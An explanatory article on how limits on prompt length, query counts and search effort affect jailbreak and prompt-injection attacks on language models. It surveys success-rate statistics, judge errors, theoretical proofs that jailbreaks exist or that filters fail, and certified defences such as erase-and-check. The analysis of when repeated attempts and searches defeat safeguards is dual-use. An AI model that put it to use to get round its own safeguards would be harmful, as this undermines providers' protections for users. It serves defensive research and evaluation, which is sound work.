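# How limits on prompt length, queries and search effort affect attacks on language models

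## What an attack budget is and how success is counted

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a large amount of text, that continues the text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The companies behind them try to prevent certain outputs, such as instructions for building weapons, but people keep finding inputs, called jailbreaks, that produce those outputs anyway. A jailbreak's chance of working depends partly on how clever it is and partly on the attack budget. The budget is the prompt length, the number of tries and the amount of searching before each try that the attacker is allowed. Anyone who runs a model wants to know how fast success grows with the budget, and whether limiting the budget stops an attacker or only slows one down.

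### The model, its safeguards and the attacker's access

A model reads and writes in tokens, chunks of text that are on average a little shorter than an English word. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. It has to fit the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, any documents, and the user's latest message. Current windows hold hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, which leaves a lot of room for an attack.

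The model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal on the first try and an answer on the fifth, which is a large part of why repeated attempts help attackers.

In refusal training, developers reward the model for declining forbidden requests until it usually declines them. A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks forbidden ones. The two layers are separable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model in two configurations, and Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The *International AI Safety Report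 2026* (2026) uses the term defence-in-depth for stacking independent safeguards so that some remain when one fails.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute NIST's vocabulary for attacks on AI systems, uses "jailbreak" only for an attack by the system's own user that is meant to get round restrictions on output. In prompt injection, instructions hidden in untrusted text can override the operator's instructions because the model receives both in one stream. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in a web page or document that the model will read later. That attacker may get only as many attempts as the victim's system happens to make, so the attack budget differs from that of a user at a keyboard.

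Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, while a white-box attacker also has its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would shift the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, and Vassilev and colleagues note that attack texts found on an open model sometimes work on a closed one. A universal jailbreak, one text or method that works across most forbidden requests, also lets an attacker do more with the same budget, because the attacker needs to search for it only once.

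### What the attacker spends

| Budget | Unit | What the provider of a hosted model can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt length | Tokens | Set a maximum (the context window is one already) |
| Attempts | One input sent and one output received | Cap queries per account or per hour, suspend accounts |
| Search steps | Revisions of the attack text | Limit only the steps that query the hosted model |
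| Computation | FLOPs, i.e. arithmetic operations | Nothing, if it runs on the attacker's machines |
| Money | Dollars | Raise the price of a query |
| Time | Hours or days | Slow the attacker down, and repair the weakness meanwhile |

The right-hand column is nearly empty for an open-weight model that the attacker runs privately. For hosted models, the limit on attempts can get in the way of research. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) left out proprietary models partly because harmful queries frequently triggered account suspensions.

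An attack can also use less of one budget by using more of another, so a low figure for one can hide a high figure for another. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that attacks allowed the same number of responses can use different amounts of computation. One attack they tested, a white-box method called GCG, searches for a string of tokens to append to the request. In their setup, the search ran for 250 steps with 512 candidates per step, or up to 128,000 candidates, and then the target model produced one response, which counts as one attempt.

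### From one attempt to many

Take a single forbidden request and let p be the per-attempt success probability, the chance that one attempt on it succeeds. Suppose p stays the same from attempt to attempt and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The attacker succeeds at least once in every other case, so

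ASR@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.01, the chance of success is 1% after one attempt, about 60% after 90 and about 98% after 400, even though the attack itself has not improved. For small p, an attacker needs roughly 0.69/p attempts for a 50% chance of success, which is 69 here. A new safeguard that stops nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded cuts p to 0.001 and raises that number to about 690. This delay is a real gain for the defender, but the chance of success still approaches 1 as long as p is above zero and the attacker can keep trying.

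The attack success rate (ASR) within N attempts, written ASR@N, is the share of requests in a set that the model answers at least once in those attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* and note that "ASR" with no suffix usually means ASR@1. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) instead defines ASR as the share of *responses* that violate its rules. If an attacker sends each of ten requests 100 times and each request succeeds exactly once, 1% of responses violate the rules, while ASR@100 is 100%.

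*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a 2023 paper that reported 89% success for a new attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for GCG. The new attack drew 392 responses per request and kept the best one, while GCG got only one response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time. The two percentages therefore measure different things and don't establish that the new attack is better than GCG.

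*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested the independence assumption on a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a harmless planted instruction to call a tool. The estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts was 99.6% when the attacker varied the prompt and 93.6% when the attacker resent the same one. The samples were small, and the interval on the second figure runs from 82% to 99%. Still, a lower chance from resending makes sense, because the attacker is stuck with one prompt's p, which may be low. The assumption also fails for adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts each attempt to the last reply, but there p can rise as the attacker learns.

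### Why an average p misleads

Requests differ in how well the model resists them, and the formula is only valid one request at a time. Suppose that half the requests have p = 0.02 and the other half have p = 0. The average is still 0.01, and a benchmark that tries each request once will still report about 1%. The curves then part company:

| Attempts per request | Every request has p = 0.01 | Half have p = 0.02, half have p = 0 |
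| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 90 | 60% | 42% |
| 400 | 98% | 50% |

The second population levels off at 50%, since more attempts don't help where p is zero. Because 1 − (1 − p)^N is concave in p, calculating it from the average p can overstate ASR@N but never understate it (Jensen's inequality).

VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, reported that a single prompt injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was using a graphical interface without safeguards. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Either some test cases had a success rate very close to zero or attempts on the same case tended to fail together, and it is hard to tell which from outside Anthropic.

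The average can also stay the same while ASR@N changes. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled two Llama 2 models 49 times per request at a range of temperatures. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Many requests had become harder to break, but more had gone from a p of practically zero to one slightly above it, and over 49 attempts that small rise had a larger effect. Forecasting ASR@N for large N therefore requires the whole distribution of p across requests, which statistical models can estimate from a modest number of attempts.

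### What a judge's errors do to the curve

Somebody has to decide whether a reply counts as a success. That is the judge, and with thousands of replies to grade it is nearly always a program: a list of refusal phrases, a classifier built for the purpose, or a chat model with a grading rubric. Let f be the judge's false-positive rate, the share of unsuccessful replies that it marks as successes. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in N attempts is

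1 − (1 − f)^N

This formula has the same form as the one for real success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes (f = 0.01), then with 50 attempts per request it would count 39.5% of requests as successful attacks even if none were. A model that never fails, scored by this judge, would therefore produce the same curve of measured success against number of attempts as a model that fails on 1% of attempts, scored by a perfect judge.

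Actual judges often have false-positive rates (f) above 1%. The judge in *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on long multi-turn attacks, had a false-positive rate of about 12% and missed about 15% of real violations, on 279 conversations with human labels. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports 3.7% false positives and 9.6% misses, but as shares of all 270 responses checked. It also reports that 94.4% of the judge's "unsafe" labels were right, which implies an f of about 13%.

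For a single reply, the judge reports a success rate of t·p + f·(1 − p), where t is the share of real successes it recognises. With p = 0.01 and the error rates from *ATTCK-R*, the judge flags 12.7% of replies, about fourteen in fifteen of them wrongly. After ten attempts, the measured success rate is about 74%, while the true rate is about 10%. These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the error rates come from replies to elaborate attacks, and a plain refusal is much easier to grade. Even so, each additional attempt gives the judge another chance to make an error.

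Schwinn and colleagues collected human labels for 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and the labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases. On a balanced subset of these replies, four other judges did little better than chance. Replies chosen this way are harder to judge than average, so that result doesn't measure the judges' accuracy on all replies. In one comparison, an attack that resamples a request many times with small random changes had the highest reported success rate, but it fell to the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that really are harmful).

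Judges also miss harm. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, with a precision of 84%. Three chat models caught between 6% and 65%. Placing a refusal sentence before harmful text changed between 39% and 88% of the chat models' correct verdicts. Gao, too, recommends multiplying the success rate by precision, but warns that this does not correct for the harm a judge misses. The correction is also less reliable for large N, because precision depends on how common real successes are. A precision measured on a set in which half the replies are harmful will be far too high for a set in which one in a hundred is. As a more direct remedy, Schwinn's group suggests collecting several flagged replies per request before declaring the model broken.

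### One set of requests, three judges

The October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues compares budgets and judges. It ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 forbidden requests. One judge, a keyword check, counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The other judges were a trained classifier and a chat model, Qwen3-30B, which graded how specific and convincing each reply was. Two of the three target models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, date from 2023, so the percentages are out of date as a measure of model safety. They are still useful for seeing how much results change when only the procedure changes.

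Translating requests into languages with little training data scored highest of the eight attacks under the keyword check (96.0%) and lowest under the chat-model judge (2.7%). The researchers read the final replies that the classifier's scorer had picked for Vicuna and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps an attacker.

Changing the budget also reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna, one that rewrites the request over several rounds and one that wraps it in layered fiction. The rewriting attack had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%, when it was allowed five parallel searches of up to five rounds each and the fiction attack was allowed a single reply. When both could produce at most five replies per request, the fiction attack led by 66% to 16%. This change also cut the rewriting attack's starting points from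 five to one, so the reversal can't be attributed to the number of replies alone.

The experiment most relevant to query limits used no attack. The researchers sent Llama 2 each of 50 requests, unchanged, 100 times at an ordinary temperature. No request succeeded on a single attempt under any judge. Within 100 attempts, 100% of the requests succeeded under the keyword check, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the chat model. An informal reading by hand gave 42%. Much of what the keyword check counted was therefore incoherent text, but about half the requests do seem to have succeeded. If every request had the same chance p of success per attempt, a rate of 50% within 100 attempts would put p near 0.7%. A single pass over 50 requests would then show no successes about 70% of the time, so finding none at N = 1 is weak evidence about N = 100.

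The team ran the full experiment only once, and Qwen3-30B helped to build some of the attacks it later judged, so small differences in the results mean little. The study also did little to examine how results vary between variants of the same attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that an attack is usually a family of variants, and that the attack success rate (ASR) for one variant is incomplete without the spread across the others.

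### Four kinds of claim

A claim such as "this model withstands 1,000 attempts" can rest on very different grounds, and mixing them up causes much confusion about budget limits.

A proof that a successful attack exists shows that, under stated assumptions about the model, some input or some number of attempts will produce the forbidden output. The proof may not show how to find that input or how much effort the search would take. Finding a jailbreak also shows that an attack exists, but only for the model tested and at the time of the test. Chouldechova and colleagues accept red teaming (deliberately trying to break a system to find its weaknesses) as this sort of "existence proof" and object only when people treat its tallies as measurements.

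Under a lower bound on the attacker's budget, every successful attack of some class needs at least a certain number of tokens, queries or operations. An attacker who uses that many may still fail.

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed against a given defence on a given input. It gives no guarantee against attacks that exceed the limit. Logically it is close to a lower bound, since "every successful attack needs a budget of at least B" and "no attack with a budget below B succeeds" are the same statement. Lower bounds differ mostly in scope, as they tend to cover whole classes of models or attacks, often in idealised form, rather than one concrete defence and one input.

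An experiment measures the share of requests on which a particular attack succeeds, given a particular budget and judge. For instance, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states in its second update that prompt injections still succeed about half the time within ten attempts, according to developers' own figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Apart from judge error and sampling noise, such a rate is only a lower bound on what the best attacker with the same budget could achieve, because a better attack may exist that nobody has tried.

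## Proofs that a large enough budget defeats a model

Several papers prove that, under certain assumptions, a language model must have a jailbreak, but most do not calculate the budget required. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) introduces a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds and uses it to calculate a prompt length at which a successful prompt is certain to exist. With plausible numbers, that length is three sentences.

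### The model as a mixture

The framework treats a language model as a probability distribution P over texts and writes it as a weighted sum of two others:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

P₋ is the ill-behaved part, P₊ is the well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. The mixture can be pictured as two authors, one of whom is picked at random to write the whole text, with probability α of picking the bad one. A reader who isn't told which author was picked can estimate it from the first few sentences and predict the next sentence accordingly, and a model that is a mixture makes exactly those predictions. Wolf and colleagues expect real models to contain an ill-behaved part because the training text contains plenty of bad behaviour, which refusal training makes rarer but, in their view, does not remove.

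A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 to +1 on some behaviour, such as politeness. The model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of its next sentence. The bad part must have an average score of γ or lower after every possible prompt, where γ is some negative number.

The last quantity, β, measures how easy it is to tell the two parts apart. Given the text P₋ has produced so far, its next sentence has one probability under P₋ and another under P₊. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, and β is a lower bound on it that holds at every point in the text. If β = 10, a typical bad sentence is at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable under P₋ as under P₊.

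### Why a few sentences can be enough

By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the bad part after a prompt s are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

The first factor is fixed once training ends, but the attacker controls the second. A prompt of k sentences drawn from P₋ has an average log ratio above βk. At least one particular text must do as well as the average, and that text is the attack. Wolf and colleagues then show that the model's average score differs from the bad part's by at most 2·(1 − α)/α × P₊(s)/P₋(s), which shrinks exponentially as the prompt grows. Requiring the difference to be below a small number ε gives their Theorem 1. Some prompt of

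(1/β)·(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences

brings the model's average score below γ + ε.

Suppose that β = 10, ε = 0.01 and log 1/α = 20, which gives the bad part a weight of about one in 485 million. The formula gives (20 + 4.6 + 1.4)/10, or about 2.6 sentences. If each sentence shifts the log-odds by exactly 10, the odds against the bad part start at 485 million to one and fall to 22,000 to one after the first sentence. They are even after the second, and 22,000 to one in its favour after the third. A tester who tried only one-sentence prompts of this kind would see almost nothing wrong.

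Better training helps little here because α enters the formula only through its logarithm. Making the bad part 1,000 times rarer adds log(1,000)/10, or about 0.7 of a sentence, to the prompt an attack needs.

### System prompts, conversations and picking the best reply

An operator can put a protective system prompt before the user's text. In the mixture picture, each well-behaved sentence in that prompt is evidence for P₊ that the attacker has to outweigh. Theorem 2 lengthens the attack by roughly β′/β sentences for each sentence of the system prompt, where β′ is an upper bound on how much a typical well-behaved sentence counts against the bad part. It also adds one sentence and a term for random variation that grows with the square root of the system prompt's length. The guarantee becomes probabilistic because the theorem treats the system prompt as a random draw from P₊.

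A ten-sentence system prompt adds about 19.5 sentences to the attack, given the team's estimates for Llama 2 (β = 20, β′ = 30 and a variance of 50 per sentence) and a 10% chance that the guarantee fails. An attacker can still easily type thirty sentences.

In a conversation, the model's own refusals add to the text an attacker must outweigh, just as a system prompt does. Theorem 3 therefore requires the attacker's total text to grow in proportion to everything the model has written. The attacker can spread this text over many messages, each somewhat longer than β′/β times the reply it has to outweigh. If the provider caps messages below that size while the model writes long refusals, the theorem no longer guarantees an attack. The cap closes this particular route, but that doesn't prove it prevents other attacks.

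The defender can also generate n replies and return only the best one. Theorem 4 assumes a perfect scorer, so the defender returns a bad reply only if all n replies come from the bad part. Even so, the guaranteed attack length rises by only (log n)/β. With β = 10, a defender who generates 100 replies instead of one forces the attacker to add only about half a sentence.

### The Llama 2 experiments

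Nobody knows how to extract P₋ and P₊ from a trained model, so Wolf and colleagues approximated them. They used Llama 2 13B chat as the good component, P₊. For the bad component, P₋, they fine-tuned the same model on statements that express an undesired attitude, such as disagreeableness or hostility to immigration. Comparing the two models gave β ≈ 20 for disagreeableness and roughly half that for hostility to immigration. Across their experiments, they estimated log 1/α to be between 18 and 30, and β between 5 and 20.

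They then fed the chat model text from a bad stand-in, one sentence at a time, and sampled 32 replies after each sentence. They sorted the replies by hand, using only the first sentence of each. They estimated (log 1/α)/β from how quickly the chat model's predictions approached the stand-in's. For disagreeableness, the estimate was 3 sentences, close to where the replies actually turned bad. A protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. With the values above, Theorem 2 would allow more than three extra sentences for a one-sentence system prompt, so the bound looks loose.

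The version of Llama 2 without chat training had a much lower β, around 1 to 2. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjecture that refusal training may make bad behaviour both rarer and easier to single out, two changes that have opposite effects on the required prompt length.

The experiments support the framework less than the matching lengths suggest, because the two measurements used different stand-ins. To measure β, the team needed a chat model that stayed well behaved while it read bad text, so they trained a stand-in on statements separated by line breaks. To make the chat model misbehave, they trained another on statements separated by the markers of Llama's chat format. Text from the line-break stand-in did not make the chat model misbehave over the lengths they tested. If that stand-in were a part of the chat model with log 1/α around 20 and β around 20, the model should have misbehaved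 after a sentence or two. The line-break stand-in may resemble no part of the chat model with appreciable weight, but the framework offers no way to know that in advance.

The behaviours tested were also attitudes, such as rudeness, and were scored on a single sentence. Eliciting a rude first sentence falls far short of eliciting a complete and correct set of forbidden instructions. The specific prompt lengths, like other results on Llama 2, are out of date.

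### Whether a cap on prompt length protects the model

Wolf and colleagues suggest that "limited prompt lengths may serve as guardrails in theory" because better-aligned models need longer attacks, but this does not follow from their theorems. Theorem 1 gives a length that suffices for an attack, whereas a cap is safe only if every successful attack *needs* to be longer than the cap. In the worked example, a two-sentence cap rules out the three-sentence prompt that the theorem guarantees, but a shorter one may still work. They note in their appendix that the lengths are upper bounds and that shorter attacks may exist.

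Proving that an attack needs some minimum length would require a ceiling on how much any single sentence can shift the odds. If no sentence could add more than M to the log odds, the bad part would need at least about (log 1/α)/M sentences to reach even odds. But β is a floor on the average shift, so it does not provide that ceiling. The estimates for Llama 2 even suggest that one sentence might be enough. The average is 20 per sentence and the variance is near 50, so the standard deviation is about 7, and a sentence that adds the 26 required in the worked example would not be unusual.

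Even a ceiling M would not be enough to certify a length cap. The framework assumes that P₋ behaves badly after every prompt, but it doesn't assume that P₊ behaves well after every prompt. Some short prompt might get a forbidden answer from P₊ without shifting the odds, and a certificate would have to rule that out too.

Any length cap that leaves a chatbot usable would allow a three-sentence prompt. A cap could matter only if the required length were hundreds of sentences, which would take a far smaller α or β than Wolf and colleagues estimated.

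### How much the assumption about α assumes

The assumption that α > 0 is stronger than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes the result as covering any behaviour that a model has a finite probability of exhibiting, and a language model gives every text some probability above zero, because it does so for every possible next token. But if P is a mixture, P(s) must be at least α·P₋(s) for *every* text s, however long. The log-probability that the model gives to a bad text can therefore never fall more than log 1/α below what P₋ gives it. With log 1/α = 20, the model may give the first two sentences of a bad text far less probability than P₋ does, but after that it has to predict the rest nearly as well as P₋ does. The assumption therefore already implies that the model will imitate the bad part when given enough of its text, and the theorem works out how soon.

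Suppose that with each new sentence of bad text, the log-probability a model assigns to the text falls another 10 below the one the bad part assigns, however much bad text came before. No positive α fits this model over unlimited text. Over a context window of 1,000 sentences, a positive α fits only if it is around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ or smaller. With β = 10, Theorem 1 then requires slightly more than 1,000 sentences, which is more than the window holds. Whether real models behave this way is an empirical question.

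Wolf and colleagues offer some evidence for the mixture. In two Llama models, a simple classifier could use the model's internal representations to tell desired from undesired statements, with an average accuracy of about 95% over 100 behaviours. This shows that the models encode the difference, but not that their output is a mixture with a fixed weight.

Experiments on learning from examples in the prompt bear on the question more directly. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a Bayesian formula to the way models' predictions change as examples accumulate. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. In the fit, tuning lowered the starting weight of unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples the weight still climbed to its maximum, much as a mixture would predict. Formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted the data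 equally well, so they don't claim that language models are Bayesian learners. In small models that they trained from scratch, one common method of preference training changed the models' knowledge of each task as well as the starting weights, so training need not act on α alone.

A constant β per sentence also looks too generous to the attacker. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, modelled the log odds after N examples as

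b + g·N^(1−r)

where b is the starting log odds (negative for a suppressed behaviour), g is a positive constant, and r lies between 0 and 1. Each further example then counts for less than the one before. The odds become even at N* = (−b/g)^(1/(1−r)). They tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no questions about unpleasant personas, and predictions on held-out data correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. The held-out data differed in how strongly the researchers had altered the model's internal activations, not in prompt length, so the figure says little about extrapolating to longer prompts.

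If the evidence in the worked example grows as 10·√N instead of 10·N, the guaranteed length rises from 2.6 to about 6.8, and making the bad part 1,000 times rarer adds about 4.1 instead of 0.7. The square root is only an illustration. Wolf and colleagues show in an appendix that their argument still holds with slower growth like this, as long as the total evidence grows without limit. Refusal training adds more to the guaranteed length under this assumption, but that length is still finite.

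### Existence and the cost of the search

Even if a proof guarantees that a three-sentence attack exists, the attack may still be very hard to find. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁷⁰ possible texts of 60 tokens, and an attacker searching blindly can try only a tiny fraction of them.

Wolf and colleagues partly answer this by proving that most sufficiently long texts drawn from P₋ work, not just one. By their estimates for Llama 2, five sentences are enough for a randomly drawn text to work with 90% probability. Drawing these texts requires access to P₋, so they used a fine-tuned model as a stand-in. Making the stand-in requires the original model's weights and some computation, which aren't counted in the prompt length.

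An attacker who has such a stand-in already has a model that misbehaves, so the attack is useful only if the target can do something that the stand-in can't. If the target is a hosted model, the attacker would have to build the stand-in from some other model and hope that its text also works on the target. The theorems don't cover that case. An attacker can also write text in the style of the bad part by hand, but experiments are needed to show how much effort this takes in practice.

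### A statistical argument about possible answers

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) avoids the two-part mixture and splits each prompt into a concept (the thing asked about) and a query (the wording around it). The concept alone determines which answers are possible, and the attacker can change only the query. An answer is a whole passage of text rather than a single sentence, as in the earlier framework.

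The key assumption is that alignment training makes harmful answers improbable but not impossible. A prompt counts as a jailbreak if the total probability p of harmful answers reaches a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 1%, an attacker with such a prompt needs at most 100 attempts on average to get a harmful answer. The attacker can reword the query to move the model's distribution over answers a distance r towards the harmful region.

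Under these assumptions, the probability that a jailbreak exists is at least

1 − c·(1 − Φ(a + r·√(m − 1)))

Here m is the number of possible answers, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a increases with the share of possible answers that are harmful. The probability is taken over the models that training could produce, so it is not an attack success rate. Because m is enormous for long passages, even a small r can push the bound close to 1.

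The bound depends heavily on c, which measures how strongly training concentrates models in the safest region compared with spreading them evenly over all distributions. If the expression inside Φ equals 3, then 1 − Φ is about 0.00135. With c = 10, the probability that a jailbreak exists is then at least 98.7%, but with c = 1,000 the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Successful safety training would make c large, so the theorem's claim that jailbreaks are unavoidable rests on the assumption that training has not succeeded too well.

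The distance r isn't measured in a unit that a provider could limit. Su and colleagues suggest that it might correspond to the computation spent on altering a query, but they give no conversion. When they changed the training objective to favour safe answers to harmful prompts, the average attack success rate over eleven kinds of input fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. These figures are for a 2024 model and are consistent with training shrinking the harmful region without emptying it.

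### Two proofs that say less about attacks

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, concludes that for any set of guardrails, some adversarial prompts will get past them. He bases this on Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics.

The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". A program can search through all proofs until it finds a proof of such a statement, and then print x. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for large n the whole program is much shorter than n bits. If it printed x, it would be a short program that outputs x, which contradicts the statement whose proof it found. So for large n no such proof exists, although the statement is true for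 some prompts.

This is sound as a result about compression, but it doesn't support the conclusion about guardrails. Nobody can prove how short a program for printing x can be, but that is a separate question from whether x is harmful or whether a filter blocks it. Vassilev even takes x from the set of prompts that the policy blocks. A filter that rejects everything would stop every attack, and the same statements about program length would still be unprovable.

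For finite context windows, Vassilev also makes the simpler point that nobody can test every prompt. He is right, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens, but this doesn't prove that an attack exists. He adds that his proofs don't show attackers how to construct an attack, and he advises defenders to keep searching for new attacks and updating their rules.

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that if analytic functions describe a model and two different target behaviours, one for harmful inputs and one for benign inputs, the model can't match both targets exactly. Analytic functions are very smooth, and the proof uses the fact that if two of them agree on any small open region, they agree everywhere that the region connects to.

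The theorem depends on the word "exactly". No analytic function equals 0 between 0 and 1 and also equals 1 between 2 and 3, but a steep S-shaped curve comes within a billionth of both. An error that small might never matter. Because the theorem puts no lower limit on the error, it can't be used to calculate the prompt length or number of attempts an attack would need.

### A filter with less computation than the model

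Providers often put a safeguard classifier in front of the model, and to save money they usually make it much smaller than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. A fast filter can therefore stop the harmful prompts only by rejecting innocent ones at practically the same rate. Producing the harmful prompts takes about as much computation as producing the innocent ones.

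The proof assumes that cryptographic time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors working in parallel. The model in the proof has enough time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't. Therefore, when a filter's computation budget is well below the model's, nobody can guarantee that the filter will catch every harmful prompt for every possible model.

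The researchers built the model in the proof for the purpose, so the result doesn't establish that every model has such prompts. They admit that their model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that some weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial later turned into real attacks. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the result, but it doesn't indicate how likely an ordinary chatbot is to have the weakness. The theorem also leaves open the effect of limiting prompt length. A harmful prompt must have room for the puzzle, so a very tight limit might rule out this construction.

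The main theorem doesn't cover a filter that has as much computation as the model. Ball and colleagues object that a trustworthy filter of that size could replace the model. They may be right, but a provider might still accept doubling the computation for a few dangerous subjects, or run the slow check after sending the reply and suspend the account if it finds a violation. Two other theorems cover much stronger filters, but they require a model that cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key.

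The paper has a similar result for filters that read the model's *output*, and it holds even when the filter has more computation than the model. The proof also constructs a standard of harm under which harmful outputs are computationally hard to recognise. An example might be a business plan whose bad consequences appear only once somebody carries it out. The researchers say output filters are trivial to build when it is easy to tell from a text whether it is harmful.

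## Proofs that a limited attacker cannot succeed

A cap on attempts protects a model if no single attempt has more than a tiny chance of success. Suppose that every attempt succeeds with probability at most q, whatever prompts and replies came before it. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is then at most

N·q

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance q of succeeding and the provider allows 10,000 attempts, the attacker's overall chance is at most 1%. This is because the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is never more than the sum of the chances for each attempt, even if the attempts aren't independent.

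The bound also holds for attackers who adapt their prompts and have unlimited computation between attempts, because no prompt has more than a q chance of success, whatever the history. N must include every attempt the attacker can make, so someone with ten accounts and 10,000 attempts on each has a ceiling of 10%.

Proving that q is small is the hard part. A tester who wants to be 95% sure that one prompt has a success rate below one in a million needs about three million attempts without a success, and the result covers only that prompt. A single undiscovered jailbreak that works half the time makes q at least 0.5, however low the average over tested prompts is. If the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, each prompt either always works or never does, so q is 0 or 1 and the bound is useful only if no jailbreak exists. If Wolf and colleagues are right that some short prompt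 makes misbehaviour nearly certain, q is close to 1.

Researchers who want a certificate therefore restrict the prompts it covers. They start from a request that a filter flags as harmful and prove that an attacker can't get it past the filter with a small number of edits.

### Erasing tokens and checking what remains

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced a procedure called erase-and-check. It needs a filter that labels a text harmful or safe, and a number d, the most added tokens it should withstand. The simplest version deals with attacks that append text to the end of a request:

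1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on the remainder. Do the same with the last two tokens deleted, the last three, and so on up to d.
3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any of these texts.

Suppose the filter flags the plain request and the attacker appends up to d tokens to it. One of the deletions removes exactly those tokens and leaves the plain request, so the procedure blocks the prompt. It doesn't matter what the added tokens are or how much computation the attacker spent finding them. If the filter is deterministic, the number of attempts doesn't matter either, since q is zero for every such prompt.

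The filter's detection rate on plain requests is therefore a lower bound on the procedure's detection rate under attack, so Kumar and colleagues could certify that bound without running any attacks. With the chat model Llama 2 as the filter, the bound was 92%, measured on 520 harmful requests. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained as a classifier, it was 100%, measured on 120 requests. Those 120 came from the same collection as the training examples, and with a sample that small, the miss rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 2.5%.

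The Llama 2 filter's output is also somewhat random, so the 92% is an average over single attempts. An attacker who resends prompts may get more than 8% of requests through.

### What the checks cost

For a suffix of up to 20 tokens, the procedure needs 21 checks: one for the whole prompt and one for each deletion. The number grows quickly when the attacker may add text elsewhere, because the procedure has to try every set of tokens that the attacker might have added. If up to 5 added tokens can be scattered anywhere in a 40-token input, the number of checks is

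1 + 40 + 780 + 9,880 + 91,390 + 658,008 = 760,099

The terms count the ways to delete none, one, two, three, four and five of the 40 tokens.

| What the attacker may have added to a 40-token input | Checks |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One unbroken block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 611 |
| Up to 5 tokens, scattered anywhere | 760,099 |
| Up to 20 tokens, scattered anywhere | about 619 billion |

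On one A100 graphics processor, the DistilBERT version of the filter took 0.3 seconds per prompt for up to two scattered tokens, 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six. The test prompts were short, averaging around 14 tokens. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens. The same filter took 0.3 seconds for a single inserted block of up to 30 tokens.

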